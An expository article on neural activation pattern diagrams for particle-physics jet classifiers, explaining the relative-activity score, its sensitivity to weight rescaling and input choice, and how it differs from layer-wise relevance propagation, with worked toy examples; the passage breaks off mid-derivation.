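# Neural activation pattern diagrams: mapping the activity of hidden nodes in a trained network

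## What the diagram shows and where it came from

A neural activation pattern (NAP) diagram is a heatmap that shows how active each part of a trained neural network is while the network processes data. Each column represents one of the network's internal layers, and each cell in a column represents one computing unit of that layer. The cell's colour shows the unit's activity as a fraction of the activity of the most active unit in the same column. Mark Neubauer, Avik Roy and Ayush Khot, all at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, introduced the diagram in 2022 for networks that classify the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions.

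In several published examples, more than half of the cells sit near the bottom of the colour scale and only a few sit at the top. Khot, Neubauer and Roy (2023), in *A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers*, present the diagram as a view of the pathways along which information travels through a network, and also use it to judge whether a network is larger than its task requires. They present it alongside three other interpretation methods, all of which rank a network's inputs by importance, and credit only the diagram with addressing the complexity of the model itself. The heatmap only measures activity. Concluding that some units carry the information, or that others are dispensable, takes extra assumptions, and it isn't obvious that they hold.

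### The parts of a network

A fully connected network, which physicists often call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a stack of layers made of nodes. Each node multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights and constants, together called the parameters, until the final output matches the labels on a large set of examples as closely as possible. The nodes between the input and the output are called hidden nodes, or neurons, and a hidden node's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

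The hidden layers in all the networks below use ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A toy network might have two inputs and two hidden nodes, with node A computing 2x₁ − x₂ and node B computing x₂ − x₁. For the input (3, 4), A's total is 2 and B's is 1, and ReLU changes neither. For (1, 4), A's total is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and B's is 3. Node A is therefore active on (3, 4) and inactive on (1, 4). An output node might subtract B's activation from A's and squash the result into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can be read as a probability, which would be about 0.73 for (3, 4) and about 0.05 for (1, 4).

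The number of weights between two fully connected layers is the product of their sizes. Connecting 90 inputs to 300 hidden nodes takes 27,000 weights, plus 300 biases. Halving both layers cuts the number of weights between them to a quarter, so anyone who wants a small network is tempted to remove nodes that look idle.

The studies mostly measure a classifier's performance by the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a random signal example a higher score than a random background example. Suppose two signal examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two background examples score 0.6 and 0.1. The signal example scores higher in three of the four signal–background pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Small differences near the top of the scale matter more than they seem to. Raising the AUC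 from 0.971 to 0.980 reduces the share of pairs in the wrong order from 2.9% to 2.0%.

### Sorting jets

When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, quarks and gluons fly out and turn into narrow, cone-shaped sprays of particles called jets. Most jets come from ordinary interactions of the strong force and form the QCD background, named after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of that force. A few come from the decay of a heavier particle. A top quark with enough momentum decays into products so close together that they look like a single jet, and a classifier has to recognise it from the jet's internal structure. Higgs bosons pose a similar problem. About 58% of them decay into a bottom quark and its antiquark, according to *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2023). Particles that contain bottom quarks travel a measurable distance before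 they decay, which leaves a secondary vertex, a point away from the collision where new tracks begin.

Both tasks use simulated jets with known labels. The top-quark dataset contains a million top jets and a million QCD jets, all within a narrow momentum range. The Higgs dataset comes from the CMS experiment's open simulated data. The same four networks appear repeatedly in work on NAP diagrams.

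| Network | Signal | Input | Hidden layers (nodes) | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoDNN | top quark | momentum and two angles for each of 30 particles | 300, 102, 12, 6 | 59,000 | 0.971 |
| MB8S | top quark | 20 shape variables, jet momentum, jet mass | 200, 200, 50, 50 | 57,000 | 0.980 |
| Particle Flow Network (PFN) | top quark | momentum and two angles for every particle | Φ: 100, 100, 256; F: 100, 100, 100 | 82,000 | 0.980 |
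| Interaction Network | Higgs boson | up to 60 tracks and 5 secondary vertices | two networks of 60, 60, 20; one of 60, 60, 24 | 25,554 | 0.990 |

TopoDNN is the simplest of these, a single fully connected network that reads the 30 most energetic particles in a jet. Khot and colleagues chose it for its simplicity, though many other top taggers outperform it. MB8S has the same kind of architecture but uses hand-designed inputs. Its shape variables, called N-subjettiness, are calculated by placing *n* axes inside the jet and adding up the particles' distances from their nearest axis, with more weight given to energetic particles. A jet with three prongs scores low once *n* reaches three.

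The Particle Flow Network consists of two fully connected networks. The first, Φ, runs separately on each particle and turns that particle's three numbers into 256. The model then sums each of the 256 numbers over all the particles in the jet, so the order of the particles doesn't matter, and the second network, F, classifies the jet from these sums. A hidden node in Φ therefore has one activation for each particle in a jet, while a node in TopoDNN has only one for the whole jet.

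The Interaction Network works on pairs. With 60 tracks there are 3,540 ordered pairs of tracks, and with 5 secondary vertices there are another 300 pairs of a track and a vertex. One small fully connected network processes every track pair and another processes every track–vertex pair. A third combines the results for each track, and the model then sums over tracks and produces two outputs, one per class. Duarte and colleagues give 30 tracks with 60 features each in their text, but 60 tracks with 30 features each in their table of settings. The table must be right, because the reported total of 25,554 parameters exactly matches a network with 30 features per track, not 60.

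### Four publications and a motive

The first NAP diagram appeared in June 2022 in *Explainable AI for High Energy Physics*, a short letter to Snowmass, the exercise in which US particle physicists plan their field's future. Neubauer and Roy (2022) drew it for the Interaction Network and, in the other half of the same figure, showed how much the AUC dropped when they masked each input feature. They noted that only a small subset of the nodes was strongly active and that masking some features barely lowered the AUC, and suggested that the model could therefore be much simpler. The letter describes the activity measure in one sentence, without a formula, and does not test the suggestion by retraining a smaller network.

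Both first appeared in the top-tagger study of October 2022, revised in June 2023. The study defines the score behind the colours (a node's summed activation divided by the largest such sum in its layer), draws diagrams for TopoDNN, MB8S and PFN, and reports on smaller versions of each. It also proposes a new tagger, the Particle Flow Interaction Network, with layer sizes chosen partly from PFN's diagrams. *Interpretability of an Interaction Network for identifying H → bb̄ jets* (Roy and Neubauer, 2022), a conference paper from November 2022, returns to the Higgs classifier and calls the score "a novel metric". The paper by Duarte and colleagues followed in December 2022 and was published a year later. It is mainly about how to share AI models so that others can find, run and reuse them, and it uses the Interaction Network with its NAP diagrams as the worked example. Roy and Neubauer co-wrote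 all four publications.

The claim of novelty holds for the score and the layout, but less so for the underlying idea. Five years earlier, *Top quark physics in the Large Hadron Collider era* (2017) displayed the nodes of two fully connected layers in a top tagger as rows of 64 bars. Many of the nodes responded clearly differently to signal and background images. Some did not, and the paper concludes that the number of nodes could be cut slightly for speed. Its candidates for removal were nodes that failed to tell the classes apart, however active they were, whereas the candidates in a NAP diagram are nodes with little activity. The two criteria need not pick out the same nodes.

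Speed is also a large part of the motive in the later work. The LHC produces about forty million background events per second, from which a system called the trigger selects roughly a thousand as interesting in real time. Physicists have been putting neural networks into the trigger on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can configure. Khot and colleagues point out that the FPGA resources a network uses and the delay it adds depend directly on its size. They add that an analysis may need many retrained copies of the same network, for instance to estimate systematic uncertainties, and each copy takes less computation if the network is small. These publications report parameter counts and classification scores but no measurements of a slimmed network on trigger hardware, so the benefit there is a reasonable inference from size.

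### Uptake since 2023

Few people outside the group that introduced the diagram seem to have used it. Roy, Khot and Neubauer ended their May 2023 conference talk, *Interpretability Inspires*, by asking whether the scores could guide a model's optimisation during training, but no one appears to have taken up the question in print. *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification* (2025), from the same group, cites the top-tagger study, but that alone does not show that it uses the diagram.

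Other recent work on jet classifiers uses different tools. *Interpreting Transformers for Jet Tagging* (2024) visualises attention scores, the weights that a transformer network places on pairs of particles. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) compares GNNExplainer, GNNShap and GradCAM, three techniques that mark the important parts of an input. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) intervenes on the network by zeroing individual attention heads and patching activations along chosen paths. It also trains small probes to test what can be read from the internal layers. Others may still have drawn NAP diagrams, since a heatmap of activations is easy to make and could be published under another name.

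Few researchers have adopted the diagram, probably in part because the field changed architectures. Khot and colleagues justify comparing nodes within a layer on the grounds that every node in a fully connected layer receives the same inputs. Transformers contain fully connected layers, but much of the interest lies in their attention mechanism, where that justification does not obviously apply. They left graph networks and transformers to future work. Their practical aim is still current, however, as the 2024 study of attention scores also raises the possibility of pruning unnecessary parts of the network.

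### Other methods with the same name

The phrase "neural activation pattern" has at least two other technical meanings, both from 2022 and unrelated to the heatmap. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* defines a pattern as a pair of sets, one of neurons that are on and one of neurons that are off. Its aim is formal verification. For a suitable pattern, a software tool can prove that the network gives the same label to every input that produces the pattern.

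The other meaning is easier to confuse with the diagram because it also involves visualisation. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) defines a pattern as a group of inputs that produce similar activations in a layer. The method records the whole layer's activations for each input in a dataset, rescales them and clusters the results. An analyst then looks at the inputs in each cluster and tries to name what they have in common, such as a species of butterfly in one of the paper's examples. The output is a set of image collections, with no cells that correspond to nodes.

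Their rescaling step is relevant to the diagram, however. They divide each node's activation by that node's maximum over the data, on the grounds that raw sizes are not comparable between nodes. The next layer's weights can shrink or stretch them, so an activation of 1 in one node may matter as much as 10 in another. The NAP diagram compares these raw sizes between nodes in the same layer.

The clustering method can leave most inputs outside any cluster. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, applied it to a network that recovers transmitted bits from a noisy radio signal. With the original settings, the algorithm left 59 to 97% of the samples unassigned, and the share rose as the dataset grew. Their refinements did not solve this. When they tuned the algorithm to leave fewer samples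 out, nearly all of them fell into one cluster. Instead of distinct groups, they found a continuum ordered mainly by the signal-to-noise ratio, which makes physical sense because conventional receivers also adapt to noise gradually. The evidence for the continuum is somewhat weaker than the evidence against the clusters, since it comes from UMAP, a projection technique that the same team found too unstable to help with the clustering. On a standard image classifier, the kind of network for which Bäuerle and colleagues designed the method, the original settings also left 73 to 95% of the images unassigned.

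## How a node's relative activity is computed

The number behind each cell's colour is the node's relative neural activity, or RNA score: its summed activation over a chosen set of inputs (the evaluation set), divided by the largest such sum in its layer. Khot and colleagues write this as

RNA(j, k; S) = Σᵢ aⱼₖ(sᵢ) / maxₘ Σᵢ aₘₖ(sᵢ)

Here S is the evaluation set, aⱼₖ(sᵢ) is the activation of node j in layer k for the i-th input, and the maximum is over all nodes m in layer k. Roy and Neubauer give the same formula for the Interaction Network, as do Duarte and colleagues.

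ReLU activations are never negative, so every score lies between 0 and 1. At least one node in each layer scores exactly 1, except in a layer where no node is ever active, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

### A three-node example

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of three nodes and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = 5, y = 2h₁ − 2h₂ + 0h₃

Node h₃ has incoming weights of zero and a bias of 5, so it outputs 5 whatever the input. If a positive y means class A and a negative y means class B, the network classifies all four of these inputs correctly:

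| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, input (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Class A, input (4, 1) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum for class A | 6 | 2 | 10 | |
| **RNA score for class A** | **0.6** | **0.2** | **1.0** | |
| Class B, input (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| Class B, input (1, 4) | 1 | 4 | 5 | −6 |
| Sum for class B | 2 | 6 | 10 | |
| **RNA score for class B** | **0.2** | **0.6** | **1.0** | |

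The brightest node for both classes is h₃, which has no effect on the output. Deleting it would not change any predictions, and a rule that divides the output among the nodes would assign it zero. The two nodes that do affect the output look half active or nearly idle.

### What the score leaves out

An RNA score is a ratio of average activations, since dividing both sums in the formula by the number of inputs doesn't change the result. The score therefore doesn't reflect how much a node's activation varies from one input to the next. On class A, h₁ outputs 2 and then 4, but it would get the same score if it output 3 both times. This is a serious omission because a classifier can only tell inputs apart through nodes that respond differently to them.

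The scores also don't depend on the absolute size of the activations, so multiplying every activation in a layer by a thousand leaves them unchanged. But changing only the most active node changes the scores, even if that node has no effect on the output. Raising the bias of h₃ from 5 to 50 changes the class A scores to 0.06, 0.02 and 1.0, and setting the bias to zero changes them to 1.0, 0.33 and 0. All three versions of the network compute the same function, yet h₁ ranges from almost dark to the brightest node in the layer.

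Because each layer has its own denominator, scores from different layers are not comparable. The top node of one layer might have an average activation of 100 and the top node of the next 0.01, and both would score 1. Even a layer that contributes nothing to the decision therefore has a cell at the top of the colour scale.

The formula also leaves out outgoing weights, so h₃ can score 1.0 even though its outgoing weight is zero. For the same reason, the score has no sign: over all four inputs together, h₁ and h₂ both score 0.4, although one pushes the output towards class A and the other towards class B.

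### The choice of inputs

A node's RNA score depends on both the network and the evaluation set. Suppose a fraction p of the evaluation set comes from class A and the rest from class B, with the inputs within each class in the same proportions as in the example. The average activations of h₁, h₂ and h₃ are then 1 + 2p, 3 − 2p and 5. As p goes from 0 to 1, the score of h₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the score of h₂ falls from 0.6 to 0.2. In real collision data, background jets far outnumber top jets, so a score computed over both classes together would be close to the background score. The published diagrams avoid this problem by scoring the two classes separately.

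Extreme inputs can still change the ranking under separate scoring. Adding the input (1, 40) to class B changes the sums to 3, 46 and 15 and the scores to 0.07, 1.0 and 0.33, which moves h₂ from second place to first. One outlier would have little effect among many thousands of jets, but a node that responds very strongly to a small share of them can still outscore a node that responds moderately to all of them.

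A node's relative activity also depends on the jets used. The top-quark dataset only covers jets with transverse momenta between 550 and 650 GeV, and the preprocessing for TopoDNN divides all momenta by a fixed 1,700. Jets from a higher range would give the same trained network larger inputs, and different nodes might be the most active.

### Rescaling a node without changing the network

Khot and colleagues treat a node's activation as a reliable guide to how strongly it takes in information and transfers it to the next layer. This assumption is weakest for the transfer, because the next layer receives the node's activation multiplied by an outgoing weight. In a ReLU network, multiplying a node's activation by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the result unchanged.

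A node with incoming weights w and bias b has activation a = ReLU(w·x + b), where x stands for the outputs of the previous layer. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c changes the node's total to c(w·x + b). Its activation becomes ca, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). If each outgoing weight v is then divided by c, the next layer receives (v/c)(ca) = va, as before. Every later activation and every output is therefore the same for every input, but the node's summed activation is c times as large.

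With c = 10 for h₁, the toy network becomes h₁ = ReLU(10x₁) and y = 0.2h₁ − 2h₂ + 0h₃. The input (2, 1) now gives h₁ = 20 and y = 4 − 2 = 2, the same output as before. The scores are quite different:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, original | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Class A, h₁ rescaled | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Class B, original | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Class B, h₁ rescaled | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

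In the original network, h₂ scores three times as high as h₁ on class B, but in the rescaled network h₁ scores highest on both classes. Rescaling also puts two of the three nodes below 0.2, the published threshold for low activity, on class A, where none were below it before.

The choices of 10 and h₁ were arbitrary. One can choose a separate c for every node, so any node that is active at least once on the evaluation set can be given any positive score, as long as some node in the layer ends up with 1. On their own, the non-zero scores in a ReLU layer therefore give no information about the function that the network computes, only about which of many equivalent sets of weights the training produced.

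Rescaling leaves two things unchanged. First, a node that always outputs zero still does so, whatever the value of c. Khot and colleagues found that many of the 256 summed values in the middle of PFN are zero for every jet of both classes, and no rescaling could produce or remove that result. Second, the ratio between one node's sums on two sets of inputs stays the same. The sum for h₁ is three times as large on class A as on class B both before rescaling (6 against 2) and after it (60 against 20). The scores do not preserve this ratio, because the layer's maximum can differ between the two sets. In the rescaled network, h₁ scores 1.0 for both classes.

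### Does training fix the scale?

Nobody picks these scales by hand, of course. Training sets them, and it might keep them comparable. The best support for this reply comes from Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. They study gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and prove that in a ReLU network it preserves the following difference at every hidden node:

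(sum of squared incoming weights) − (sum of squared outgoing weights)

They leave out biases for simplicity but note that the result also holds with biases, when a node's bias is counted as one of its incoming weights.

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss (the error that training reduces) with respect to that weight. The sum of squared weights in a group therefore changes at −2 times the sum of each weight multiplied by its derivative. Let vₘ be the weight from the node to node m of the next layer, and gₘ the derivative of the loss with respect to node m's total. The derivative for vₘ is a·gₘ, where a is the node's output, so the outgoing sum of squares changes at −2a·Σvₘgₘ. By the chain rule, the incoming sum of squares changes at −2z·ReLU′(z)·Σvₘgₘ, where z is the node's total and ReLU′ is the slope of ReLU. Since z·ReLU′(z) equals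 ReLU(z), which is a, the two rates are equal and the difference between the sums never changes.

This removes the freedom to rescale. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by c makes the difference grow with c, so only one version of the node has the same difference as at the start of training. If the initial weights are small, that difference is close to zero, and the node must end up with incoming and outgoing weights of similar overall size. For h₁ this means an incoming and an outgoing weight of √2 each, which rules out the version with weights of 10 and 0.2. The toy network's h₃ is also ruled out, because its bias of 5 and outgoing weight of zero give a difference of 25, which could not have come from small initial weights.

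So the reply is partly right. It excludes the most extreme examples, including the one above, but not a constant node. If h₃ has an outgoing weight of 5, it is perfectly balanced. It then adds 25 to the output for every input, and an output bias of −25 cancels this, so the network computes the same function as before. With h₁ and h₂ also balanced, the class A scores are 0.85, 0.28 and 1.0, so the brightest node, h₃, still carries no information about the class. Such a node is consistent with the theorem, though the theorem doesn't imply that training would produce one.

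The evidence from real training runs is also weaker than the theorem. Du and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three weight matrices on 1,000 data points, using ordinary gradient descent with small steps. After 10,000 steps from a balanced start, the sums of squared weights for the three matrices were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. They also state that the differences never exceeded 0.14, so 42.90 is probably a misprint for 43.90. From an unbalanced start, the sums were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. An initial gap of about 9 between the first two matrices remained, but it mattered less as the weights grew. These figures are totals for whole layers, whereas a NAP diagram compares individual nodes within a layer.

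The theorem also doesn't cover the jet classifiers, because Khot and colleagues trained all their networks with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. The weights therefore don't move in proportion to the gradient, as the proof above requires. Du and colleagues leave such adaptive methods to future work. The scales in a trained tagger probably don't differ wildly, but that doesn't guarantee that a node with a score of 0.15 matters less than one with a score of 0.3. Anyone with the trained weights could check the scales by comparing each node's incoming and outgoing weights.

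### Activations below zero

The range from 0 to 1 depends on ReLU. Some other activation functions, such as tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, produce negative values that can cancel positive ones in the sum. For example, a tanh node that outputs 0.9 for every top jet and −0.9 for every background jet separates the classes perfectly, but its sum over equal numbers of each is zero.

Dividing by the layer's maximum also causes problems when sums are negative. If the sums in a layer are 3 and −6, the scores are 1 and −2, so the node with the larger response in magnitude gets the lower score. If the sums are −1 and −4, the maximum is −1 and the scores are 1 and 4. Negative scores would also be confusing in the published diagrams, which use negative values to mark the background class. The sign also means little, because flipping the signs of all of a tanh node's incoming weights, bias and outgoing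 weights doesn't change the network's function.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, causes a milder version of the same problem. Its output dips to about −0.17 when a node's total is near −0.75, then rises back towards zero for more negative totals. If a node outputs −0.17 on nine inputs and 1.53 on a tenth, its outputs sum to zero even though it responds strongly to one of the inputs. The rescaling argument does not hold exactly for tanh or GELU, because multiplying their input by c does not generally multiply their output by c. These issues do not affect the existing diagrams, which all come from ReLU networks.

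### Other ways to measure activity

Several simple changes to the score would fix some of these faults. The table shows their results on the toy network over all four inputs, before and after h₁ is multiplied by 10. Each measure is scaled so that the highest value in the layer is 1, except for the firing frequency and the mean divided by the node's own maximum.

| Measure | Original (h₁, h₂, h₃) | h₁ rescaled (h₁, h₂, h₃) |
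|---|---|---|
| Sum, as in the RNA score | 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.1, 0.25 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.1, 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 1.0, 0.1, 0 |
| Firing frequency | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Mean divided by the node's own maximum | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 |
| Average deviation from the mean × effect on y | 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 1.0, 1.0, 0 |

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative activations from cancelling, but it changes nothing in a ReLU network. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) correctly gives the constant node a score of zero, but it still depends on scale. The firing frequency, which is the share of inputs on which a node's activation is above zero, doesn't depend on scale. But it doesn't distinguish a constant node from an informative one, and here it is the same for all three nodes. Dividing by a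 node's own maximum, as Bäuerle and colleagues do before clustering, also removes the scale but still ranks the constant node highest.

Only the last measure gets the toy network right in both versions. It multiplies a node's average distance from its mean by the change in y per unit of the node's activation. Khot and colleagues use essentially this measure elsewhere in the same study. They found that layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for sharing out a network's output among its inputs, gave some inputs high scores largely because of their average values, which had little to do with telling the jets apart. They therefore scored each input, and each of PFN's 256 summed values, by how much its deviations from the mean shift the output. The NAP diagrams still use the plain sum, which can also give a node a high score because of its average value. The drawback of the corrected measure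 is that it no longer measures activity alone, because it depends on everything between the node and the output.

### Particles, pairs and padding

For TopoDNN, MB8S and the second half of PFN, each node has one activation per jet, and the formula specifies everything except which jets to use. Φ and the Interaction Network process particles, tracks or pairs one at a time, so a node can have up to thousands of activations for a single jet, but the formula takes only one. The published definitions don't specify whether to add these activations, average them or take the largest. Adding them gives more weight to jets with many particles, while averaging them weights all jets equally.

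They don't say what happens to empty entries either. The top-quark dataset has room for 200 particles per jet and fills unused places with zeros, and Duarte and colleagues likewise enter absent tracks as zeros. An input of zeros can still produce a nonzero activation, because each node adds its bias. For example, a jet might have 50 particles and 150 empty places. One first-layer node might have a bias of 0.1 and an average activation of 0.2 on real particles, and another a bias of −0.1 and an average of 0.4. If only real particles count, the sums are 10 and 20, and the scores are 0.5 and 1.0. If the empty places count too, they add 15 to the first node's sum and nothing to the second's, so the order of the nodes reverses, with sums of 25 and 20 and scores of 1.0 and 0.8.

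The problem is worse for pairs of tracks. In a jet with 20 real tracks, only 380 of the 3,540 ordered pairs consist of two real tracks. The other pairs, which have at least one empty place, contribute about 89% of the activations in the sum unless the code filters them out.

The answer should be in the code. The public repository for the top-tagger study is FAIR4HEP's *xAI4toptagger*. Its introductory page doesn't mention pooling, but the repository contains the trained networks and notebooks with the explainability studies for each type of model. FAIR4HEP has also published code for the Interaction Network. Recomputing the scores for Φ with and without the empty places would show how much of that diagram comes from padding.

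## Activity and relevance are different quantities

A NAP diagram shows how active each node is, but published descriptions often read as if it showed how much each node matters to the decision. Duarte and colleagues, for instance, take the scores to mean that some nodes play "very important roles in propagating the necessary information" while others participate less. That is closer to a description of relevance, the share of a network's output that an attribution rule assigns to a node or an input. The same research computes relevance using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but almost always for a network's inputs rather than its hidden nodes.

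### Passing the output backwards

LRP starts from the network's output for one input and works back a layer at a time. At each step, every node divides its relevance among the nodes that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its total. A node j with activation aⱼ contributes aⱼwⱼₖ to node k of the next layer, where wⱼₖ is the weight between them. The basic rule, as Khot and colleagues write it, is

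rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₘ aₘwₘₖ) rₖ

Here m runs over all the nodes in j's layer. The output node's starting relevance is its value before the final function converts it into a probability.

The rule conserves total relevance. For any node k, the bracketed fractions for all j add up to 1, so node k passes on exactly the relevance it received. Summing over the layer gives Σⱼ rⱼ = Σₖ rₖ, and repeating the step down to the inputs gives input relevances that add up to the output.

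In the three-node network from the previous section, the input (2, 1) produces activations of 2, 1 and 5 in h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the outgoing weights are 2, −2 and 0. The contributions to y are 4, −2 and 0, which add up to y = 2. Dividing each contribution by the sum and multiplying by y gives relevances of 4, −2 and 0. The negative value means that h₂ lowered the output. At the input layer, the 4 from h₁ goes to x₁ and the −2 from h₂ goes to x₂, while h₃ has no relevance to distribute.

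The most active node, h₃, is thus the only one with no relevance. The relevances of h₁, h₂ and h₃, averaged over the two class A inputs, are 6, −2 and 0, and their RNA scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0.

In a ReLU network, if the denominator also includes each node's bias and so equals the node's total input, every node's relevance is its activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that activation. A NAP diagram shows only the activation. To derive the formula, let gₖ be the change in the output per unit of aₖ, and suppose that rₖ = aₖgₖ in one layer. For each active node k, the activation and the denominator are equal and cancel, leaving rⱼ = aⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ, summed over active nodes, which equals aⱼgⱼ. The formula therefore carries over from each layer to the one before it. At the inputs, it is the known equivalence between basic LRP and "gradient times input", which *When Explanations Lie*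 (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) uses in its analysis of attribution rules.

If the bias is included, it takes a share of the relevance, so the relevance assigned to the inputs no longer adds up to the output. Agarwal, Hay and colleagues (2020) consider this a minor drawback in *Explainable AI for ML jet taggers using expert variables*, which applied LRP to jet classifiers before the first NAP diagram appeared. *Playing the network backward*, a more recent work on attribution, likewise describes relevance as conserved except for the share absorbed by biases and by the small constants that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero.

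### The gamma rule

Leaving the bias out of the denominator preserves the total but can make the shares enormous. For example, a hidden node that receives contributions of 3 and −2.9 and has a bias of 1 has an activation of 1.1. If the output changes one for one with the activation, the node's relevance is also 1.1. The two contributions sum to only 0.1, so the basic rule gives the first input 3/0.1 × 1.1 = 33 and the second −31.9. These still add up to 1.1, but neither is a sensible share for a node whose activation is 1.1.

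Khot and colleagues therefore use a variant called LRP-γ, which gives extra weight to positive connections:

rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ) / Σₘ aₘ(wₘₖ + γw⁺ₘₖ)] rₖ

Here w⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and γ is a number chosen in advance. The numerator and denominator use the same expression, so the fractions still add up to 1 and the total is conserved. With γ = 1 and positive inputs, the contributions in the example become 6 and −2.9, and the relevances shrink to about 2.1 and −1.0.

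For the toy network at (2, 1), γ = 1 gives relevances of 2.67, −0.67 and 0. As γ grows, they approach 2, 0 and 0, and the counter-evidence from h₂ disappears. The network and the input don't change, so the amount of credit depends partly on the analyst's choice of γ. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists this sensitivity to the choice of rule as one of LRP's weaknesses, and conservation and fine-grained explanations as strengths.

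The γ rule can also create the problem it is meant to fix. At the class B input (1, 2), the ordinary contributions to y are 2 and −4. With γ = 1 they become 4 and −4, so the denominator is zero. This can happen at an output node because its total may be negative. Using the basic rule for the last layer avoids this.

### Rescaling does not change relevance

The rescaling that can give a node almost any RNA score doesn't change the node's relevance under either rule. Multiplying a node's activation by a positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves each product aⱼwⱼₖ the same. It also leaves aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ the same, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change a weight's sign. The node therefore receives the same relevance. It also passes that relevance on in the same proportions, because all the contributions it received from the layer below are c times as large, and c cancels between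 the numerator and the denominator.

| Input (2, 1) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, original | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Activation, h₁ multiplied by 10 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Relevance, basic rule, either version | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Relevance, γ = 1, either version | 2.67 | −0.67 | 0 |

This is an advantage over activity, but relevance still depends on more than the function the network computes. Suppose we replace h₁ with two copies that have outgoing weights of 3 and −1. The network still computes the same y for every input. Under the γ rule with γ = 1, the contributions at (2, 1) become 12 and −2 from the copies and −2 from h₂, and the relevance of x₁ falls from 2.67 to 2.5. The basic rule still gives x₁ a relevance of 4.

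### An input with high relevance and little use

Relevance also needs testing, and the top-tagger study includes a good test. For background jets, LRP gave the jet's transverse momentum a very large score in MB8S, the tagger with hand-designed shape variables. Khot and colleagues found this suspicious because the momentum has a very similar distribution for top and background jets and almost no correlation with the other inputs. It can therefore hardly help the tagger tell the jets apart, either directly or through those inputs.

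When they retrained the network without it, the AUC stayed at 0.980 and the accuracy at 0.928. The background rejection (the inverse of the fraction of background accepted when the network keeps 30% of the top jets) fell from 796 to 775. The published table doesn't give the spread over repeated trainings, which is needed to judge that difference.

TopoDNN shows a similar pattern. LRP gave several particles' momenta the highest relevance for both kinds of jet, while two other methods, masking and SHAP, favoured angles. Masking replaces an input with its average over the dataset and measures the fall in AUC. SHAP averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the remaining inputs. The angles they ranked highest have clearly different distributions for the two classes, but some of the momenta that LRP ranked highest do not. Retraining TopoDNN without the most energetic particle's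 momentum lowered the AUC only from 0.971 to 0.970.

Retraining alone wouldn't show that LRP is wrong, though. It tests whether the task requires an input, whereas LRP is meant to measure how much one particular trained network relies on it, and that network might use an input that another could do without. The stronger evidence against LRP is that the jet momentum is almost constant. Because the dataset covers a narrow momentum range and preprocessing divides the values by 1,000, this input always lies between 0.55 and 0.65.

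Khot and colleagues' explanation is that relevance includes the contribution of an input's average value. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) similarly classes LRP as an implicit-baseline method, meaning that it compares each input with a built-in reference value. In a linear model that value is zero, since an input x with weight w receives relevance wx, the change in the output from setting x to zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also notes that LRP is equivalent to removing one input at a time in purely linear networks. But no jet in the dataset has a momentum of zero, so the input's relevance reflects a difference that never occurs in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices, including the choice of baseline.

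### Differential relevance

The remedy in the top-tagger study is to compare each input with its average. Let f(x) be the output before the final sigmoid, and let f(x∖k) be the output after replacing input xₖ with its average x̄ₖ. To first order,

f(x) ≈ f(x∖k) + (∂f/∂xₖ)(xₖ − x̄ₖ)

The last term is the differential relevance, δrₖ. Because of conservation, f(x) is the sum of all the relevances r(xᵢ). Likewise f(x∖k) is the sum of the same terms, except that r(x̄ₖ) takes the place of r(xₖ). If the other relevances do not change when xₖ is replaced, they drop out on both sides, which leaves

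r(xₖ) ≈ r(x̄ₖ) + δrₖ

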